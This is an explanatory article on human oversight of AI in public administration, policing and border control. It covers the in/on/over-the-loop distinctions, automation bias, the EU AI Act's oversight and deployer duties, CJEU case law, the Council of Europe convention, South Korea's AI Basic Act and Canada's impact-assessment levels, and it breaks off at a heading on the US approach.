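# Human oversight as a condition for accountable AI in public and security institutions

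## What human oversight means in government and security work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberate arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it to reduce risk. Governments use AI in administration, policing, border control, intelligence and defence, largely because it saves time, and nearly all promise that a human will oversee it. That human may be a clerk who must sign each refusal, a controller who watches a bank of screens or an official who reads a monthly report.

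At a border crossing, for example, a camera might film the queue while software compares each face with the photographs on a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold. An officer must then decide whether to stop the traveller. The software performs remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by face, by comparing them with a database. The company that builds or sells the software is its provider, and the border agency that uses it is the deployer. The officer may also use a language model to summarise the traveller's file. The language model is general-purpose AI, a model that people can prompt to do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. Its summary comes with no similarity score, and the officer can usually check it only by opening the file.

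### Oversight, accountability, transparency and appeal

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a job that an organisation deliberately assigns to someone, who monitors the system's operation and output and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. It measures success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), concentrates on real-time oversight, the only kind that lets an operator act before an output takes effect. The Australian government's glossary *Key terms* has a looser definition that covers supervising, approving or auditing. An agency whose only oversight of an AI camera was a yearly audit could meet the Australian definition, but it would lack the real-time oversight that the EDPS considers most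 consequential.

Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, submit to judgement on it and face any consequences. An agency can have oversight without accountability: if the officer can override the camera but nobody logs who was on shift, no one will answer for a wrongful stop. The rules can also hold the officer responsible for a gate that locks by itself. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how decision support affects people who oversee a drone, is relevant to this second case. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. A court need not share these self-reported perceptions, but they fit the usual philosophical view that responsibility requires both influence and understanding.

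Transparency means people can find out that a system is in use and how it reaches its outputs. But an officer who knows exactly how a matching system works may still have no way to intervene. The EDPS warns that explanations mostly cover a system's routine behaviour and can make users trust it too much in unusual cases, where a human check matters most.

The right to appeal belongs to the traveller and applies after the decision. Someone who is stopped, misses a flight and wins an appeal a month later has had a remedy, but the appeal did not prevent the stop. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) still includes accessible appeal routes among the features of good oversight, partly because the organisation can use the feedback to improve the system. That feedback will be one-sided, because a wanted person whom the camera missed will not appeal.

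### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect. At the border, for example, a watchlist alert shows the officer the live image and the watchlist image side by side, with a similarity score and the reason for the listing. Nothing happens to the traveller until the officer confirms or dismisses the match. The officer compares the faces, looks at the passport and may ask a question before deciding. The log records the alert, the decision, the time and the officer's name. A well-designed form also includes a reason for the decision, whether the officer confirms or dismisses the match. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let an output stand when they lack a good explanation for rejecting it.

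A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Here the match closes an automatic gate and summons a patrol. The officer sits in a control room, sees the same pair of photographs among the feeds from other gates, and has a short time to decide whether to cancel a stop that is already under way. The software logs every alert and every stop, but the officer adds an entry only when cancelling. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the log whether the officer examined and accepted a match or never saw it.

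A human is over the loop when people set the system's aims and limits and review its overall performance, not each case. The gate diverts the traveller to an interview room without anyone checking the match. A senior officer has already decided who may go on the list, how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and when the camera must be off. Each month that officer reviews the totals of alerts, stops and mistaken stops, decides whether to change the similarity threshold or withdraw the system, and signs the review as the record.

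Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two arrangements by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no output can take effect without their approval, and on the loop if the output goes ahead unless the person stops it. An officer who gives a mandatory sign-off out of habit is still in the loop, so being in the loop does not guarantee that the officer is paying attention. The same officer can also be in the loop for one part of a system but not another, for example when they approve each stop while the software adds faces to the list on its own.

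Terms for human oversight vary between sources. Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as the anticipatory form of "on the loop" oversight. The closest term for this in the ethics guidelines published by the European Commission is "human-in-command". The Australian glossary adds a category, human out of the loop, for systems that run without any human interaction.

There is also a substantive disagreement about whether an officer who must approve each match is overseeing anything. Baum and Laux hold that oversight in the statutory sense belongs to someone outside the decision who can correct it, whereas the approving officer is part of the decision. They note that European legal writing often treats the two roles as the same. One person can fill both, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also overrides it, but they want designers to treat the overlap as a problem. Sterz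 and colleagues describe the danger as a role conflict. An officer whose job is to catch wanted people has a motive to confirm a doubtful match that a colleague whose only job was to check matches would not have.

### Four requirements for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that an overseer must meet all of four requirements to achieve this.

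Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer lacks it if the "dismiss" button only records an opinion and the gate stays shut, which Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option. A rule or a manager can also remove this power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. A person may also have only partial power. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points to people who must choose between several bad outcomes because they cannot shut the system off. An officer who can dismiss single matches but cannot switch off a malfunctioning camera is in roughly that position.

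Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. The officer lacks this access if the screen shows only the word "match", if the watchlist photograph is fifteen years old and undated, or if nobody has mentioned that the camera performs badly when facing a low sun.

Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it through. An exhausted officer at the end of a double shift may lack it, and so may a rested one after hours without an alert. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where the fault lies in the job because it is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a somewhat similar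 problem in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of 82 test answers. Over twenty minutes, many tried to check every test and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

Fitting intentions means that the person overseeing the system wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. An officer who dislikes a particular nationality and confirms weak matches against it does not meet this condition. More often, an officer may put the number of stops first because a supervisor counts them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override the system. According to the EDPS, management put throughput above accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

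Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three requirements, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If they are right, an officer who lacks power or knowledge is not morally responsible for a wrongful stop, whatever the job description. They caution against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility differ.

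The four requirements rest on argument, not on a trial of border officers. They also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough at a given border post, so two inspectors could apply the same test and disagree. The EDPS adopts the list with one change, replacing self-control with "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. It stresses that operators must not fear consequences from their employer for overriding, which shifts attention from the officer's state of mind to the employer's conduct.

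### Automation bias and the solely automated decision

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. For example, an officer may confirm a match between a traveller and a wanted man because the score is high, even though the passport gives a different name and the traveller is plainly younger. Sterz and colleagues observe that the bias is especially likely with a system that works well, because it is then rational for users to turn to other tasks. When this has no bad consequences for a while, psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". In experiments, researchers have found automation bias in radiologists at every level of experience. Officers may also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct match because they distrust the camera or trust their own judgement too much.

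The bias also matters in European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Law Enforcement Directive both refer to solely automated decisions. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to apply them, equates these with decisions made without meaningful human intervention. If an officer confirms every match without reading it, the agency's decisions may therefore count as solely automated. Police in Durham, England, kept the final say when they began using a reoffending risk score in 2017, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they frequently followed the score. It argues that agencies should presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice moved partway toward this view in the SCHUFA case, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Whether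 a watchlist score could count in the same way is a further question of interpretation.

### Which documents bind whom

How much of all this the border agency must do depends on the kind of document that asks for it.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it seldom binds individual officers until their government passes a law or issues orders to carry it out. Demand for a new treaty is strongest for autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many who want a rule on these weapons want it to secure meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and direct the use of force closely enough to be responsible for it. The exact content of this requirement is disputed.

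A statute binds the people and bodies it names, and courts or regulators can enforce it. The EU's AI Act works this way in every member state. Its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI, the EU's legal category for listed uses that carry extra duties, to design their systems so that people can effectively oversee them. A statute can also exempt some uses from its requirements. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, but allows an exception in policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* page includes a short summary above the article, but notes that its summaries are not legally binding, so a traveller's lawyer could rely only on the article itself.

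An administrative directive is an order from a government to its own departments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is one. The United States federal policy on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, belongs with it. Officials who ignore such an order answer to their superiors. Outsiders usually cannot sue on it alone, and a later government can rewrite it without a vote in the legislature. (An EU directive, such as the one on law enforcement, is a different thing, a law that each member state must write into its own.)

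A strategy sets out aims and sometimes funding. If a minister falls short of those aims, a court will not ordinarily find a breach. Non-binding guidance advises people on how to do the work. The EDPS offers its checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and states that it is not a formal compliance tool. The checklist is still far more practical than Article 14 and would help the officer more. It recommends that an agency record and analyse every override, sample its decision logs at a fixed rate, cap each operator's workload per shift and let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

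Governments, armed forces and their critics differ on what human oversight should be. Lawmakers in the European Union and South Korea legally require it of those who build or use certain systems. Administrative policymakers call for more human review of decisions with graver effects on a person. Many police and border agencies rely on the officer's decision as the safeguard, and treat the machine's match as a lead for a trained person to check. In defence, some states rely on commanders' judgement under existing law, while others want an international rule on how much control humans must keep over the use of force. Those who doubt that individual reviewers can oversee these systems effectively favour institutional control, and want organisations to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

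## Oversight as a legal duty in Europe and South Korea

Supporters of a statutory duty of human oversight argue that a border agency's promise of oversight protects travellers only if someone outside the agency can enforce it. They also want the law to list the uses that require oversight, so that an agency can't decide for itself whether a system is serious enough to need it. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators worldwide have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a briefer oversight duty and much smaller fines.

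The EU's AI Act is largely a product law. Its stated purpose is to improve the internal market through uniform rules and to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI (European Union, 2024, recital 1). The oversight duties therefore begin with the provider, who must build a system that people can oversee. The agency that assigns someone to oversee the system has further duties.

### Which systems carry the duty

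Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, public benefits, law enforcement, and migration, asylum and border control. The list covers a camera that compares everyone in a queue with a watchlist, so the oversight duty applies to it. The duty does not apply to a gate that only checks a traveller's face against their passport photograph, because the annex excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

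The language model that summarises the traveller's file is harder to classify. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed use as not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but never if it profiles people. A provider could call the summary preparatory, and the traveller's lawyer could answer that a summary that leaves out an acquittal influences the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, points out that calling a system "just a chatbot" does not determine its classification, which depends on the system's purpose and how the organisation actually uses it. A 2026 review of the Act in the document register of the Council of the European Union leaves the classification of some specific uses to guidelines that had not yet been issued.

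### What the provider and the agency owe the officer

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lists what a system like the watchlist camera must enable an overseer to do while it is running. At the border, the officer must be able to understand the camera's capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions, so the provider should disclose that accuracy drops when the lens faces a low sun. The officer must also be able to interpret a match correctly, which is hard to do if the screen shows only the word "match", and to stay aware of automation bias. The officer must be free to disregard, override or reverse any match, and must be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

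All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider might reasonably let each officer dismiss a match but let only the shift supervisor use the stop button. Of the four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set out, Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access in some detail. It addresses self-control only by mentioning automation bias, and it does not address the overseer's intentions.

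The provider can build a safeguard into the camera, such as a warning that a watchlist photograph is old. It can also specify one for the agency to carry out, such as a limit on how long an officer watches the screen. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the instructions for use, so if the instructions include such a limit, the agency must respect it.

Article 26 also requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency would fall short on training if nobody taught the officer to compare unfamiliar faces, and on authority if a manager discouraged overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres. Support presumably includes enough colleagues to cover the screens, but the article doesn't define the term or set a staffing level. It leaves agencies free to organise their own resources.

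Several of the agency's other duties affect whether the officer's check can work:

- A public authority must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, so someone has to look before the camera goes live.
- The agency controls the watchlist, so it must make sure that the photographs are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. A fifteen-year-old picture may well fail.
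- If the agency has reason to think that the camera presents a risk even when officers follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the supervising authority, and suspend its use.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

### The second confirmation

The watchlist alert triggers the two-person rule in Article 14(5). Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and each must separately verify and confirm the match before the agency acts on it. Under recital 73, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and automatic log entries can be sufficient proof of both checks. The Act does not require the second person to work without knowing the first person's verdict, but merely countersigning it would hardly count as separate verification.

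The watchlist officer could still end up acting alone, because the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The obvious argument for such a law is the labour cost of a second reviewer. Under this wording, though, an agency needs a legal basis for the exception and can't exempt itself because it is short of staff.

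If many legislatures use the exception, the rule will apply mainly to deployers outside these fields, such as a stadium operator, if data protection law allows the operator to identify faces in a crowd. The check would then be weaker for the people a false match can harm most, since they may be arrested or refused entry.

### Live recognition, later searches and predictions

For some uses, the Act requires more than human oversight. Article 5 bans police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Under the text of Article 5 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police relying on these exceptions must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, and a judge or an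 independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start using the system before they have authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Whether the watchlist officer's agency needs that authorisation depends on where the camera points. Recital 19 excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so a camera over the passport queue falls outside the Article 5 procedure. Under the same recital, an airport can contain both kinds of space. If police turn the camera to search the departures hall for a suspect, they need a judge's authorisation.

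When police use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires them to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Police don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every search in the police file and report each year to the supervising authorities, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

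Article 5 also bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban reflects the principle that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and it is limited to predictions about criminal offences. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) describes an exception for tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. On this wording, having an officer review a banned prediction would not make it lawful, because the officer's assessment must already rest on such facts. The ban does not affect a watchlist drawn from arrest warrants, but a watchlist of travellers whom a model had scored on age, nationality and travel habits could well be unlawful, however carefully the officer compared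 their faces.

These policing rules don't bind every EU country equally. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that they rest on the data protection article of the EU treaties, while the Act's other prohibitions rest on the internal market article. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs in this field, and recitals 40 and 41 release Denmark, and in some circumstances Ireland, from rules including the limits on live recognition.

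### What applies now

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but the officer's other protections do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU legislature postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards, late guidance and national authorities that did not yet exist, and keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have raised costs without justification. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the same new dates for the deployers' duties.

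| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation and Law Enforcement Directive, on solely automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 5: live recognition by police, crime prediction from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: uses listed in Annex III, including the watchlist camera | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
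| Latest date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the duties began | 2 August 2030 |

The grace period in the last row applies to a system's type and model, not to each unit. If a provider sold a camera model before December 2027 and has not changed it since, a border agency that buys one in 2029 would have until August 2030 to comply. AI components of the EU's own large border and police databases have a separate deadline at the end of 2030.

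The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Until December 2027, this weaker duty is the only training duty in the AI Act that covers the watchlist officer.

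Detailed guidance on Article 14 was still missing when the Omnibus passed. The regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, with particular attention to local public authorities. It sets no deadline, only an expectation that support will be ready in due time. European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally references a standard of this kind, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

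### Decisions without a person

Data protection law fills part of the gap in the meantime. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations take cues from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when planning their oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

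Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the equivalent for police. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. The directive will usually govern if the watchlist officer detains a traveller as a suspect, but refusing entry on immigration grounds will usually fall under the GDPR.

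Both rules depend on the word "solely", which gives an agency an incentive to add a person to the process and do nothing more. The Court of Justice of the EU has limited this in two rulings.

*Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022) began when a Belgian human rights association challenged the law under which airlines give passenger records to the state. National units check the records against databases and preset risk criteria, and EU law requires a person to review each match individually before the unit passes it on. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found the automated match wrong for at least five out of every six people identified.

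Judging by the figure, reviewers at the border may have to reject many matches. But the figure counts only rejected matches, so it doesn't measure how many false matches reviewers accepted or how many correct ones they rejected. The matches also came from names and travel data rather than faces.

The Court then set out what makes the review adequate. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for avoiding discrimination. The units must document their work so that others can verify its lawfulness. Authorities that receive a match must, where appropriate, give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the automated result. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review, partly because a reviewer who can't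 find out why the program produced a match can't meaningfully check it. It is therefore unclear how far the ruling applies to a model that the provider trained once and then froze. The ruling interprets the passenger-records directive, so it doesn't directly bind the watchlist officer. But a national court deciding what "effective" oversight means at a border could easily borrow from it.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned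 that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score that another company had calculated.

The Court's reasoning applies more closely to a watchlist when a central police unit sends matches to border posts that act on them nearly every time, much as the lender did. It applies less closely when one agency both runs the camera and decides on the stop, because that agency can explain both steps and the gap that troubled the Court is smaller. The ruling interprets the GDPR in a dispute over credit, and the Court would have to extend it to the police directive, whose wording is slightly different. Even so, an agency can no longer assume that a nominal human decision at the end makes all the earlier steps merely preparatory.

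### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to adopt oversight and transparency measures suited to the context and risk, and to provide procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. It does not require measures as specific as a stop button or a second reviewer.

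The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report from September. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The treaty still needs at least four more, including all three from member states, because the EU is not a member state.

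Portfolio gives some reasons for the delay. Signing a treaty is easier than taking it through parliament and the ministries, and ratification would bring governments closer to a conference of the parties that could interpret the text and monitor how it is implemented. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Signing still has some legal weight, because the law of treaties already requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose.

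The convention's entry into force might change little for the watchlist officer in an EU country. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act. The convention could matter more in signatory states that have no comparable statute.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's statute took effect on 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty formally began almost two years before the EU's. It also uses a list to define the systems it covers, which it calls high-impact AI. The United States federal government uses the same term but defines it differently. The South Korean list covers sectors such as energy, drinking water, health care and transport, along with hiring and loan decisions, decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, and the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigation or arrest. A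 camera used to find wanted people would appear to qualify.

Article 34 requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The article also calls for a risk management plan, explanations of results as far as technically feasible, a plan to protect users, and records of the measures taken. The Act itself does not list what an overseer must be able to do, as EU law does, and it does not require a second person to confirm a biometric match.

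The duty falls on those who develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An organisation that only uses a finished tool ordinarily counts as a user. If a Korean border agency buys a system instead of running its own, the law may therefore place the oversight duty on the supplier and leave the agency without an equivalent of Article 26.

Enforcement of South Korea's Act is lenient. The science ministry can order a business to correct a breach and, if the business ignores the order, fine it up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Like the EU's Act, the Korean Act excludes defence and national security uses. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the EU exclusion narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

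### The case for law and the objections to it

The main argument for a statute is that it can be enforced. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the traveller will be able to complain to a supervising authority and, for many decisions, ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Breaches of the deployers' duties can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A statute can also help the officer, who can point to a legal duty when a supervisor objects that the officer overrides the system too often.

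This argument is weaker for public bodies than for companies. The Act lets each member state decide whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. Police may also withhold sensitive operational data from some of the reports they must send to regulators. Fines get the most attention, but an agency exempt from them would still face complaints, inspections and lawsuits.

Supporters of a statute also argue that it protects people equally. They say a traveller shouldn't get a careful check at one border and a perfunctory one at the next, and that people who can't afford a lawyer benefit most from safeguards they don't have to request. The EU's uniform text serves this aim, but the Danish and Irish opt-outs work against it. So does the exception to the two-person rule, because national legislatures can make different decisions about it.

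The objection about burden has already had some success. In the Omnibus, lawmakers conceded that the Act had produced a compliance burden "heavier than expected", then delayed the high-risk duties and weakened the one on AI literacy. Defenders can reply that the recitals attribute the problem to missing standards and institutions that were set up late, which are failures of preparation, and that Article 14 already scales oversight to a system's risk, autonomy and context. That is a fair answer for a large border force with its own lawyers, but it helps a small municipality less, because someone there still has to work out what a proportionate measure would be. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, finds the Act clear in its aims but much less clear about what users of AI systems must do.

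Critics also expect agencies to comply only on paper. The IAPP's article on evidence gaps reports that teams asked to prove human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The other IAPP article warns that people don't always judge AI output well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. An officer with the right certificate and complete documentation could therefore still confirm every match, including wrong ones.

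Supporters can answer the complaint about charts by arguing that a chart doesn't satisfy Article 26. It shows only who holds a post, while the article requires that person to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an inspector can demand evidence of each. *Ligue des droits humains* supports this answer because it requires objective criteria and records. The worry about judgement is harder to answer from the statute. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires an agency to measure how often its officers catch a false match, for instance by inserting known errors among the alerts. The Commission could recommend such tests in its guidelines, and a regulator could treat their absence as a sign that oversight is not effective, but an agency could comply with the text of the two articles without ever running one.

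## Oversight scaled to the stakes in administrative policy

Canada, the United States and Australia set their rules for government AI mainly through orders to their own departments. These orders are quicker to revise than legislation. The EU, for example, needed a new regulation to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. Officials who favour such orders argue that human involvement should increase with the harm a wrong decision could cause, because staff have limited attention. A clerk who must approve every change of address has less time to examine a cancelled pension. These officials also expect AI to keep changing and want to be able to correct faulty rules quickly.

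These orders change quickly. Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019 and calls for a review every two years. The chief information officer announced changes after the third review in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and more followed on 24 June 2025, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to all federal agencies, published a memorandum on AI under President Biden in 2024 and replaced it under President Trump in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argues that federal guidance on risk assessments, inventories and routes of recourse has an outsized effect on whether the public trusts government AI.

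### How Canada's score sets the human's role

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a federal department uses a system, tool or statistical model to make an administrative decision about someone or a related assessment. Such decisions affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a person to the process, as it might hope to do under the European rules on solely automated decisions. A Canadian border agency that used watchlist matches to help decide whom to admit would normally have to assess the system, even if its officers checked each match carefully.

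The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions add up to 169 points for risk. Up to 55 of these points come from questions about the data, up to 52 from questions about the impact on people, the economy and the environment, and the other 62 from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions award up to 77 points for safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and a recourse process. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level.

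A department completes the questionnaire when it begins to design the system and again before launch, and it must publish the final result. The level then determines how much the department has to do. The directive's 2023 text set these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely effects of the decision | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
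| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A tool that helps staff with their workload could fall at the lower end of the scale. The Government of Canada has published an assessment, in French, of a machine-learning model that identifies Employment Insurance claims to recalculate, so that officers can start with those where a new calculation matters most to the claimant or the programme. Suppose a similar tool had these invented scores: 20 points for its data, 11 for its impact and 21 for everything else. Its total of 52 would be 31 per cent of the maximum, which is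 Level II. The department would have to publish an expert's review, or a summary of it, and tell claimants about the system. But the tool could rank the claims, or even recalculate them, without an officer's approval.

If a tool that ranks claimants' files wrongly puts one last, requiring an officer to make the final decision would do little for that claimant, because the officer might not open the file for months. Regular checks on a sample of low-ranked files would help more. A low level of human oversight therefore doesn't necessarily leave a gap in protection, provided someone makes those checks.

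Suppose a department buys software that rates visa applicants and recommends which to refuse. With 36 points for impact, 32 for data and 42 for the rest, it would score 110, or 65 per cent, and be classed as Level III. The safeguard discount would lower the score to 55 per cent, which is still Level III. An officer would have to make the final decision on each application, and the process would need specific points at which people intervene. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, would have to approve the system before launch. Refused applicants would be entitled to a meaningful explanation in plain language and to information about any available recourse.

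The discount matters most when a project scores just above the threshold for a level. If the 15 per cent is a share of the risk score, the discount moves a project with 87 to 99 points from Level III to Level II. Good safeguards could therefore remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. A department can earn many of the points for safeguards through consultation and audit trails, which are useful but don't replace a person's judgement on an individual case.

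The weighting can also lower the level assigned to a system with severe effects. A project with every available point for impact and type of decision, and none in any other area, would score 60, which is 36 per cent, or Level II. Any real project would have other risks, but the calculation shows that the level measures the risk of the whole project, including its data, and only partly the harm to the person affected by the decision.

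The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft that preceded the 2025 amendments, kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It specified that this person would review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and could override them. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could also override the system. Departments would have to document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use what they learned to correct faults. The government similarly describes the adopted amendments as improving senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

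An override log would address part of the weakness in the EU's Articles 14 and 26, which don't require agencies to measure how officers perform. If visa officers overrode one recommended refusal in ten for applicants from one country and almost none for another, a manager would have reason to examine the model. The log would not reveal the wrong recommendations that officers accepted. To find those errors, the department would need to review accepted refusals a second time or give officers test cases with known answers.

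AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions with little supervision, will be harder to score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that systems may interact, and agents may carry out tasks, in unintended ways. It advises departments to always consult on whether the directive applies. An agent might request a document, set a deadline and close the file when the deadline passes. Together these steps can amount to a refusal, even though none of them looks much like an administrative decision.

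### The American test of a principal basis

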